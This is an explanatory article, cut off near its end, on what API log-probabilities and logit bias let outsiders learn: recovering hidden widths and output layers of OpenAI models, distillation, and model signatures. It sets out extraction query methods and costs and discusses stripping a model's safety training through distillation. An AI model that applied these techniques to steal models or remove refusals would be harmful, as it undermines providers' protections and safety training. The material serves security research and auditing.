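# What exposing log-probabilities through APIs lets outsiders copy or strip from aligned models

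## Log-probabilities and what an API can return

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Most users see only the tokens picked. Developers who use a model through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) have sometimes been able to request the probabilities too. Providers usually return them as logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs.

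The companies that sell API access mostly keep their models secret. They also give the models safety training so that they refuse requests such as help with building a weapon. Engineers call a model trained this way aligned. Log-probabilities carry information about both the secret model and its safety training, because they cover the replies the model nearly gave as well as the one it gave. How much they help an outsider copy the model or strip its safety training depends on which log-probabilities the API returns.

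### From an internal vector to a probability

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the model's hidden width. A final matrix, the output layer, turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, per token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives typical sizes. LLaMA models, whose parameters Meta has published, have hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

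The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and their logits after some request are 2, 1 and 0, then the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

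A log-probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability, so the three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0, and any lower probability has a negative one. Logarithms are convenient for longer texts because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, whereas multiplying the probabilities soon produces very small numbers.

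Now add 5 to every logit, making them 7, 6 and 5. Each exponential grows by the same factor (e⁵, about 148), the sum grows by that factor too, and the division cancels it. The probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% again. The formula for the log-probability shows why:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The subtracted term is the same for every token (2.41 in the first version of the example), so log-probabilities reveal the logits only up to a shared constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes this geometrically, with softmax sending every point on the same diagonal line in logit space to the same distribution.

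An outsider loses little by not knowing the logits' absolute level, because the gap between two log-probabilities still equals the gap between the two logits. The outsider can therefore choose any convenient zero. Carlini and colleagues set the most likely token's logit to 0, which turns the example into 0, −1 and −2. Finlayson and colleagues subtract the average instead and would get 1, 0 and −1.

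### Levels of access

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked levels of access to ordinary classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. The levels range from the bare label, through the label's score and the top few scores, to raw logits for every label. They expected attacks to become more effective at each level. The levels for language models are much the same, with an additional one for an option called logit bias.

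| Access | What a caller gets in the three-token example |
|---|---|
| Text only | "Sorry" |
| Chosen token's log-probability | "Sorry" at −0.41 |
| Top-K, here with K = 2 | "Sorry" at −0.41 and "Sure" at −1.41 |
| Top-K with logit bias | The same, plus a way to bring "Well" into view |
| Full vocabulary | All three log-probabilities |
| Published weights | All three for any input, plus the internal vector and the output layer |

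Outsiders can estimate some of this information from text alone. Someone who sends the same request a thousand times, with sampling that follows the model's probabilities, will see "Sorry" about 665 times and "Well" about 90. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated sampling as a less efficient fallback for researchers who lack log-probabilities. It is impractical for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million tries.

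Top-K access returns log-probabilities for the K most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) put the maximum K at 5. *Parameters*, the documentation for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, puts it at 20. The hidden tail is the total probability of all the tokens that the interface does not show. In the example, the tail is 9.0% and only one token is missing, so the caller can find that token's probability by subtraction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the caller can still work out the tail's total, but not how it is divided among the missing tokens.

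Logit bias lets the caller steer the output by adding a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling. OpenRouter documents a range from −100 to 100, where the extremes should ban the token or force its selection. Combined with access to top-K log-probabilities, logit bias also lets the caller measure differences between logits. For example, if the caller adds 5 to the logit of "Well", the logits become 2, 1 and 5. The top two tokens are now "Well" at −0.07 and "Sorry" at −3.07, a gap of 3. Subtracting the bias of 5 correctly places "Well" 2 below "Sorry". With enough queries, the caller can repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.

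Full-vocabulary access would make the trick unnecessary, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete logits. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size and expense of sending so many numbers, and perhaps to fear of abuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, can read all of its probabilities. Researchers therefore often develop attacks on these models, but the attacks work on a commercial service only if its API returns enough information. Many APIs return less than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared three model families, and only OpenAI's GPT still offered log-probabilities on recent flagship models.

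### What developers do with the numbers

The most common use of log-probabilities is to gauge a model's confidence. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model sorts newspaper headlines into four categories. It put practically 100% on one category for each of two clear-cut headlines, but for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it put 97.23% on "Art" and 1.39% on "Sports". A developer can let software file the clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide to the same feature in Google's Gemini models, suggests flagging any answer where the top two log-probabilities are close together. Both guides also use log-probabilities for autocomplete and to check whether a retrieved document supports an answer.

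A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In one test, OpenAI asked a model whether an article on Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer particular questions. The article only partly covered two of them, yet the model assigned a probability of 99.14% to "False" for one and 99.59% to "True" for the other.

Researchers use log-probabilities to evaluate other models. When a language model grades a text from 1 to 5, it tends to give the same few whole numbers. A method called G-Eval gets finer grades by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" gives a score of 4.4. This use may be fading, as Hsiao found that on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a carefully worded request for a stated confidence held up better than G-Eval on tasks where human raters disagree. In safety testing, *Expanding External Access To Frontier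 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can estimate a model's capabilities more accurately from log-probabilities than from samples of text.

### Exact recovery and imitation

People were copying models through their confidence scores well before chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cloud services that let customers train small prediction models and, in some cases, charge others to query them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values with each answer.

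An outsider can use those values to recover an entire logistic regression model. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Reversing that conversion turns every answer into a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. For example, if a model with one feature returns 0.731 for an input of 0, then s = 1, so the constant is 1. If it returns 0.953 for an input of 1, then s = 3, so the weight is 2. A model with d features takes d + 1 queries, which averaged 41 across the two-class models in the experiments and reached 113 at most. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents.

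The attack also worked on live services. Copying a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's platform took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, and the models were tiny compared with language models.

Returning only the label and hiding the score increases the number of queries needed to copy a model, but does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues also collected labels alone and trained their own model to give the same labels, choosing further inputs where their current copy was least certain. For linear two-class models, an average of 827 queries produced a copy that matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. That is about twenty times as many queries as solving equations took, and for some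 other kinds of model the factor reached 100.

An attacker who solves equations recovers the model's exact parameters, while one who trains on the model's answers gets a different model that imitates its behavior.

Jagielski and colleagues made both ideas more precise. For many neural networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact weights from queries, because doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves every answer unchanged. The best the attacker can get is a network that computes the same function. Imitation can aim at accuracy (giving right answers) or fidelity (giving the same answers as the original, mistakes included), and fidelity has a limit. In an experiment with small pictures of clothing, copies trained on the original's answers agreed with it on about 93.4% of test images. Matching the random starting point and the order of the training data raised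 agreement only to 93.7%.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, consider recovering a model's internals a more serious threat than imitating its behavior, because it makes later attacks easier. Recovery is also much harder to carry out at scale. None of the earlier methods for recovering whole networks that Carlini and colleagues (2024) reviewed scaled to production language models, so anyone who wants a complete working copy has to imitate the model's behavior instead.

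### Distillation and KL divergence

Developers usually imitate a language model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs can be plain text or probabilities, and probabilities teach more per example. In the three-token case, a student that learns from text is trained only on "Sorry", as though the teacher's probabilities had been 100%, 0% and 0%. If it learns from the probabilities instead, it gets 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which also show how the alternatives rank.

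Jagielski and colleagues measured the benefit on image classifiers. Their teacher was trained on a billion Instagram images, and their students were trained on about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 labels. They counted how often the right label was among a student's top five guesses. For the larger student, the rate was 83.5% after training on ImageNet's own labels, 84.8% after training on all of the teacher's scores, and 85.0% after training on only the teacher's top five scores. The scores below the top five apparently didn't help here, though they covered only 995 labels, far fewer than a tail of 100,000 tokens.

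To say how close a student has come to its teacher, researchers often use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P is the teacher's distribution and Q is the student's. In the example, a student that gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.27 from the teacher. If training changes the student's probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.009, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping the teacher and student in the formula would change the first figure to 0.31. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so someone with top-K access has to assume probabilities for the tokens outside the top K before computing the divergence.

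### Cloning, transplanting and removing safety training

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, including a dangerous recipe. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Because a refusal is a string of tokens, this later training must change the model's token probabilities. After a harmful request, the probability that the next token is "Sorry" might rise from 9.0% in the base model to 66.5% in the aligned one.

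An outsider could have several uses for the change that safety training makes to a model. Cloning copies the change along with everything else, by distilling the aligned model into a student that refuses what its teacher refuses. It succeeds to the extent that the student refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data. Transplanting applies the change to a different model that never had the training. It succeeds if the recipient begins to refuse harmful requests and keeps its own skills.

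Removing alignment means getting a model's skills without its refusals. Evidence of this must show that the refusal rate fell and that scores on ordinary tasks held steady, because a model damaged badly enough to produce gibberish also stops refusing.

The same experiment can fail as one of these and succeed as another. For example, a student that learns its teacher's abilities but not its refusals is a poor clone, but whoever trained it has in effect removed the safety training. None of the three requires exact recovery, since refusing is a behaviour and imitation can capture behaviour. Recovering only the output layer exactly wouldn't achieve any of them, because that matrix just converts an internal vector into logits, and the rest of the network computes the vector.

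## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models in 2024

In early 2024, two teams independently found ways to learn about the output layer of a commercial language model through its API. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and universities, recovered the whole layer of two older OpenAI models, apart from an ambiguity that no outsider can resolve. Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated the hidden width of GPT-3.5-turbo, a newer chat model. OpenAI kept such details secret. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave no model size, architecture or training method, and some outsiders had guessed the sizes of commercial models from their benchmark scores.

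Carlini and colleagues thought of a way to recover a model's last layer in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs then serving commercial models. They had a working attack in November, warned the affected companies in December, and then held their paper back for the customary 90 days. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Part of the mathematics had a precedent from 2021, when Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used a similar method to extract a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public.

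### Why the responses fit in a small space

The method works because the output layer computes the logits from a much shorter internal vector, for example 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers. Each logit is a weighted sum of those same numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently.

A toy model with a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. The output layer holds two weights for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two numbers in the internal vector by the token's two weights and adds the results. Suppose three prompts produce the internal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1):

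| Token | Weights | Logit after prompt 1 | Logit after prompt 2 | Logit after prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Well" | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sure" | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "The" | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that the response to prompt 3 is twice the response to prompt 1 plus the response to prompt 2:

2 × (1, 0, 1, 1) + (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 3, 1)

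This happens because the internal vector (2, 1) is the same mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiplying by a matrix preserves mixtures. Every other response from this model will also be a mixture of the first two. For example, no prompt could make it return (2, 1, 3, 2), because if the logits are 2 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Well", the logit for "The" must be 1.

For a model of any size, write W for the output layer, with one row per token and h columns, where h is the hidden width. Put the internal vectors for n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The matrix of responses is then

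Q = W · H

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. In the toy model it is two. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of the matrices in it, so the rank of Q is at most h, however many prompts the outsider tries. It equals h if the prompts are varied enough for their internal vectors to cover all h dimensions and if W has no redundant columns. The outsider can therefore find the hidden width by sending prompts until the rank stops rising. The responses fill a space that Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image, and they trace the argument to earlier work on the softmax bottleneck.

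APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the pattern still holds after the outsider subtracts each response's average from its values. In the toy model, the three averages are 0.75, 0.25 and 1.75. Since 1.75 = 2 × 0.75 + 0.25, the centred responses obey the same equation as the originals.

Computers store logits with limited precision, so a real response is never an exact mixture of earlier ones, and every response would count as new under a strict test. Both teams instead used singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each independent direction. The three toy responses have singular values of 4.24, 1.73 and 0, which gives a width of two. If rounding had turned the 3 in the last response into 3.01, the singular values would have been about 4.25, 1.73 and 0.002. The third is no longer zero, but it is over 700 times smaller than the second. Carlini and colleagues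 take the width to be the number of singular values before the largest proportional drop.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" tests the method on six open-weight models with known widths. On Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden width is 2,048, the singular values showed no drop with fewer than 2,048 responses. With more responses the drop appeared, and it stayed in the same place as the number grew. The estimates for five of the six models were within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. Inspecting the model showed that its internal vectors used only 757 directions at normal precision. The missing directions appeared at higher precision but were very faint. The method therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be slightly less than its designed width.

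### From the width to the layer itself

The outsider can also use the responses to build a working copy of the output layer. In the toy model, any two responses that are not multiples of each other can serve as the columns of the copied matrix. The responses to prompts 1 and 3 give these weights: "Sorry" (1, 2), "Well" (0, 1), "Sure" (1, 3) and "The" (1, 1). They are not the true weights, but they reproduce all the model's logits if the internal vectors change to match. For prompt 2, for instance, the internal vector becomes (−2, 1), and the copied weights then give the correct logits, (0, 1, 1, −1).

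The copy equals the true layer multiplied by a two-by-two matrix G, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Any other invertible G would have worked too, because

W · g = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g)

Here g is the internal vector and G⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes G. The outsider sees only the left side, and infinitely many pairs of layers and internal vectors produce it. More queries would not reveal which pair the model uses. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the common transformer designs, someone could build a second model that has a different output layer and adjusted earlier layers but answers every prompt identically.

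The copy preserves some facts about the layer, such as that the weights for "Sure" are the sum of those for "Sorry" and "Well". It doesn't preserve lengths or angles. The true weights for "Sorry" and "Well" are at right angles and the copied ones are not, so an outsider can't use the copy to judge how close two tokens are in the model's own geometry. The outsider also doesn't know what any single number in the internal vector stands for. In a model with a hidden width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, the layer has about 410 million weights, and the unknown matrix has about 17 million entries.

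An outsider can remove about half of the unknown numbers by fitting an ellipsoid to the model's responses. Most language models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the output layer, so all the internal vectors lie on a sphere. The output layer turns this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits lie on its surface. The fitted ellipsoid reveals how the layer stretched the sphere, but not how it rotated it. Carlini and colleagues made this work on Pythia-14M, a tiny open-weight model, but the computation grows too steeply with the width for production models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) repeated the recovery on a toy model with a width of 64 and argued that no one can recover the remaining rotation, since it leaves every logit unchanged.

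Carlini and colleagues also suggested a possible way to identify the true layer among the infinitely many candidates, but didn't try it. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take. Perhaps only the true layer consists entirely of permitted values. Finding it is a type of problem with no known efficient general solution, though particular cases may be easier.

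### Getting logits from a top-5 API

The method described so far requires a logit for every token, but OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top five. Carlini and colleagues therefore used logit bias, which the API allowed on up to 300 tokens, to push other tokens into the top five. They kept the model's most likely token there as a reference and added four others with each query. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the outsider needs the full set of logits for thousands of prompts.

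They found several ways to reduce the number of queries. To learn only the width, an outsider needs logits for slightly more tokens than the width and can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. An outsider can also get many queries' worth of data from one query by putting a very strong bias on one token, which makes the model repeat it. Each repetition lengthens the text that the model is continuing, so every position in the reply acts as a new prompt with its own top five tokens. A smaller bias on four other tokens keeps them in the top five at each position without interrupting the repetition.

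In tests, this approach recovered logits to about 23 bits of precision. The team also devised a method that needed no reference token and so should have yielded five logits per query, but it was so sensitive to rounding that it took more queries and gave about half the precision.

Finlayson and colleagues faced a different obstacle because OpenAI's API did not always return the same log-probabilities for the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware and giving slightly different results. They left the top two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between their log-probabilities, which varied slightly from copy to copy, to identify which copy had answered. As a result, each query revealed one fewer new logit, and they needed extra queries to collect a complete set from at least one copy.

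Log-probabilities reduced the number of queries the attack needed, but an outsider who could set logit bias could carry it out without them. After prompt 3 in the toy model, the logit for "Sure" is 1 higher than the logit for "Sorry". Someone who sees only the chosen token can find this gap by raising the bias on "Sorry" until it replaces "Sure", which happens just as the bias passes 1. The most efficient version that Carlini and colleagues found adjusts many tokens at once and takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returns the top five log-probabilities. None of their attacks worked without logit bias, so companies such as Anthropic that had never offered it were not vulnerable to them.

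### What the researchers recovered

Carlini and colleagues considered both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 vulnerable. They published results for neither, because they attacked only models for which they had advance permission. OpenAI gave it for five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Output layer | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
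| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered, error 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered, error 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5-turbo widths because that model was still in wide use. The paper's best-known figure, an estimated cost of under $2,000 to recover GPT-3.5-turbo's full output layer, applies to the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version was four times as high.

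The error is the typical difference between a recovered weight and the true one, after the researchers chose the matrix G that best aligned the two layers. Calculating it requires the true weights, so it is used only to evaluate the attack. On the six open-weight models, the errors ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, while randomly chosen weights were off by about 0.02. If that baseline carries over to ada and babbage, their recovered layers were 30 to 40 times closer to the originals than random guesses would have been.

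The evidence for the last three models is weaker. The researchers write that both parts of the attack worked on all five models, but they say in the notes to their results that they didn't extract the layer from the last three, to keep the weights secure. They projected the costs for those models from each model's size. The projections are believable because the attack uses the same steps at any width, but nobody has published a recovered output layer from a GPT-3.5 model.

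The team also learned that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, one of two common ways that models rescale their internal vectors. Unlike the other method, LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension. This loss shows up as a drop in the singular values once the outsider subtracts the average response from every response, and both models showed that drop. The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-3.5-turbo because they had deleted its log-probabilities before they thought of it. They deleted all the other data from the attack as well.

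The team extracted the layers of two models, ada and babbage, that OpenAI was about to retire. OpenAI shut them down on 4 January 2024 and set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the other three models, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed those three as awaiting shutdown, so outsiders probably can't repeat the experiment on any of the five.

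Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 responses from a newer version of the model for under $1,000. When they had tested their method on small Pythia models, the singular values dropped exactly at each model's known width. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit, because faulty responses can only make the width look larger. If about 500 of the responses were corrupt, a model with a width of 4,096 would produce the same result. They settled on 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two.

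That last step is shaky because model widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI confirmed to the other team that babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and neither are the widths of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. The measurement supports a width of no more than about 4,650, and 4,096 is a reasonable guess within that limit. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of that width. They added that the total could be much higher if the model activated only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

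### What one layer means for safety training

The toy model shows why an outsider learns so little about refusals from the output layer. Its internal vector is (x, y). The logit for "Sorry" is x and the logit for "Sure" is x + y, so "Sure" has the higher logit whenever y is positive. Someone who has the output layer knows this rule, but the earlier layers determine whether a request for a bomb recipe makes y positive or negative. Two models could share the same output layer and respond to that request in opposite ways. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a provider can change a model's responses by retraining part of it, without changing the output layer.

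The researchers extracted layers only from ada and babbage, which also had little safety training to expose. OpenAI lists both as base models, separately from the versions it had trained to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which did refuse harmful requests, both teams recovered only the model's width.

An attacker who wanted the model's refusal behavior would need to reach the earlier layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do that. Their method depends on the output layer being linear, which lets responses mix like the columns in the toy example. The earlier layers include nonlinear steps, which don't preserve mixtures, and the argument fails if there is even one such step.

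Khilar argues that a better technique would not be enough to recover the earlier layers, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a toy model with one nonlinear layer below the output layer, Khilar changed the weights in ways that left every output the same. Of the 2,048 weights in one of that layer's matrices, 87.5% could vary freely, because the model's inputs never involved them. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left the outputs unchanged, so even the number of neurons was impossible to determine. The responses did correctly suggest a narrow nonlinear layer underneath, because they spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about eight.

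This result is for a small artificial network, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models open. It also offers limited reassurance to a company worried about imitation, because the only weights an outsider can't determine are those that don't affect the model's answers. Someone who only wants a copy that behaves the same way doesn't need them.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning the output layer. They thought it might strengthen other attacks, or that an outsider could learn how a company's fine-tuning service works by watching the layer for changes, but they tested neither idea. The width is of some commercial interest because it hints at a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that knowing it would help a competitor much, since it neither reveals the layer's weights nor improves the competitor's own model.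 Carlini and colleagues valued the result more as a demonstration, because most people in the field, themselves included, had thought precise extraction from commercial models impractical. As far as they knew, no one had extracted exact information about the inside of a deployed transformer before.

The most clearly useful finding for copying a model's behaviour is a shortcut from Finlayson and colleagues. Once an outsider knows the toy model's responses to prompts 1 and 2, two logits from any new response are enough to calculate the other two. If "Sorry" has a logit of 5 and "Well" has a logit of 2, then "Sure" must have 7 and "The" 3. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the shortcut cuts the number of queries per full response from at least 20,000 to about 800.

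The outsider first has to collect a few thousand full responses the slow way. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $500 on an API like GPT-3.5-turbo's, or about $2,700 if the API switched between four slightly different copies of the model. One person could do this and publish the results for everyone else. A top-K interface with logit bias therefore hid much less of the tail than it appeared to, and a student model could have learned from the teacher's complete distributions at a small fraction of the earlier cost. The researchers weren't alarmed, because distillation was already a familiar threat and their method only made it more efficient. The opportunity has since narrowed. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that the major models no longer accept the queries Carlini and colleagues used to reconstruct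 the logits.

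## What a few responses reveal about a model's identity, number format and hidden instructions

Copying an output layer requires thousands of complete responses, but an outsider can learn other facts about a model from much less data. One complete response is enough to tell which of several known models produced it. Twenty log-probabilities from a single query are enough to infer how precisely a model's software stores its logits. Researchers have also reconstructed hidden prompts from a few thousand log-probabilities for each token of a reply.

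### How an ellipse identifies a model

Carlini and colleagues had fitted an ellipsoid to a model's responses to learn more about its output layer. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) showed that this shape, which they call an ellipse, is different for each model and so can identify which model produced a response. The shape arises because models rescale their internal vectors onto a sphere, which the output layer then stretches. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common rescaling methods, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the vectors differ only in direction.

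The four-token toy model has a hidden width of two, so its sphere is a circle. Suppose the model rescales its internal vectors to a length of 1. The vector (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The output layer then produces logits of 0.6 for "Sorry", 0.8 for "Well", 1.4 for "Sure" and −0.2 for "The". The squares of the first two logits add to 1 for every prompt.

A second model's output layer might give twice as much weight to the first number in the internal vector. In both models, the logit for "Sure" is the sum of those for "Sorry" and "Well", and the logit for "The" is their difference. The linear pattern that reveals a model's width is therefore the same for both, but their ellipses differ. To test whether the second model produced the response above, a checker works backwards through that model's output layer and gets the internal vector (0.3, 0.8). This vector has a length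 of 0.85, but the second model only uses vectors with a length of 1, so it did not produce the response. The difference of 0.15 serves as the distance to the ellipse.

The two toy ellipses cross at two points, where the check would fail. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a response will almost never land on another model's ellipse by accident. Real models often multiply each entry of the rescaled vector by a learned factor and add a learned constant, but this only stretches and shifts the ellipse. The check also works on log-probabilities once the checker has subtracted their average.

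Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models, Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT OSS. Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers used the tokens all four share to translate each model's responses into the others' output spaces. The translated responses all had the correct linear pattern, so only the ellipse could distinguish them from real ones. Each response was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from one saved slightly earlier in its training.

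The checker needs the model's output layer and the learned factors and constants, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. Only the provider of a closed model has these parameters, so the researchers propose the ellipse as a secret that a provider could share with a trusted auditor. Their experiment did not identify any commercial model.

The check also needs at least as many log-probabilities as the model's hidden width. A caller who gets only the top 20 can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm a match. Changing the temperature, which divides every logit by the same number, has little effect on the check because it moves all responses the same distance from the ellipse. Retraining has a larger effect, because adjusting a stolen model's last layers gives it a new ellipse. The signature is therefore a poor way to track stolen models.

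In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token outputs. The method is meant for customers who reach a model through a reseller and have no technical way to confirm which model answered.

### Why the ellipse is hard to forge

A forger would want to invent a response that lies on another model's ellipse. Faking the linear pattern is easy, since the forger can collect a few thousand real responses and mix them. But mixing responses that lie on an ellipse usually gives one that doesn't, just as the point halfway between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. Every known method therefore starts by working out the whole ellipse from real responses.

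In d dimensions, the equation of an ellipse has d(d + 3)/2 unknown numbers, and the forger needs about one response for each. That means five responses for the toy model, 131,840 for a model with a width of 512, and about 8.4 million for one with a width of 4,096. Each response must also cover about d tokens. If the API shows only a few tokens at a time, each response takes a number of queries proportional to d, so the total number of queries grows roughly with the cube of the width.

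Finlayson and colleagues calculated the cost of these responses at OpenAI's rates for September 2025. They would have cost $1,056 for babbage-002, which has a width of 1,536, and about $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. For a model with a width of 8,192 at GPT-4 Turbo's price, they would have cost more than $16 million. By comparison, Carlini and colleagues estimated that copying babbage-002's output layer would cost $12.

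The forger then has to solve the equations. Solving n equations in n unknowns typically takes time proportional to n³. Here n is about d²/2, where d is the width, so the time grows with the sixth power of the width, and doubling the width makes the job take 64 times as long. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta timed the calculation on 64 processors for ellipses with 8 to 256 dimensions. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they extrapolated these times to 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B.

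They warn readers not to take those figures literally. An attacker with a large budget could use far more than 64 processors, so the growth rate matters more than the number of years. Memory is another obstacle, because the amount needed grows with the fourth power of the width, reaching about 280 trillion numbers at a width of 4,096.

The largest language model whose ellipse they fitted has a width of 64 and a million parameters. The fit came close to the true stretch, rotation and position. It slightly underestimated the stretch because real models add a tiny constant when they rescale vectors, which leaves the vectors just inside the sphere. The newer method considers only ellipses, while the one Carlini and colleagues had used could return other surfaces and so sometimes failed on small models.

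Forgery may still be possible, because someone could find an easier way to fake a single response than copying the ellipse. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier argument defined forgery as faking a response but showed only that copying the ellipse is hard.

Their own alternative signature uses only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. They proved that finding an output layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a very large class of difficult problems also has one. Current APIs reveal too little for this signature to be useful. In one test, telling Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version required the top 2,481 tokens in order, and commercial interfaces return at most about 20. Publishing complete rankings may not be a safe substitute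 for publishing probabilities, because complete rankings were enough to recover an approximate output layer from a small open-weight model.

### Inferring the number format from 20 log-probabilities

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they can represent only certain values. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the values near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. BF16 uses half as many bits, which saves memory and time, but its values near 1 are about 0.008 apart. In the two common 8-bit formats, the gaps near 1 are 0.125 and 0.25. Providers rarely disclose which format they use.

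Logits stored in a coarse number format can only take values on a coarse grid. Log-probabilities usually fall off that grid because the software subtracts a shared constant, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), computed in FP32, from every logit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues realised that an outsider can undo the subtraction by searching for a constant that, when added to the log-probabilities, puts them all back on the grid.

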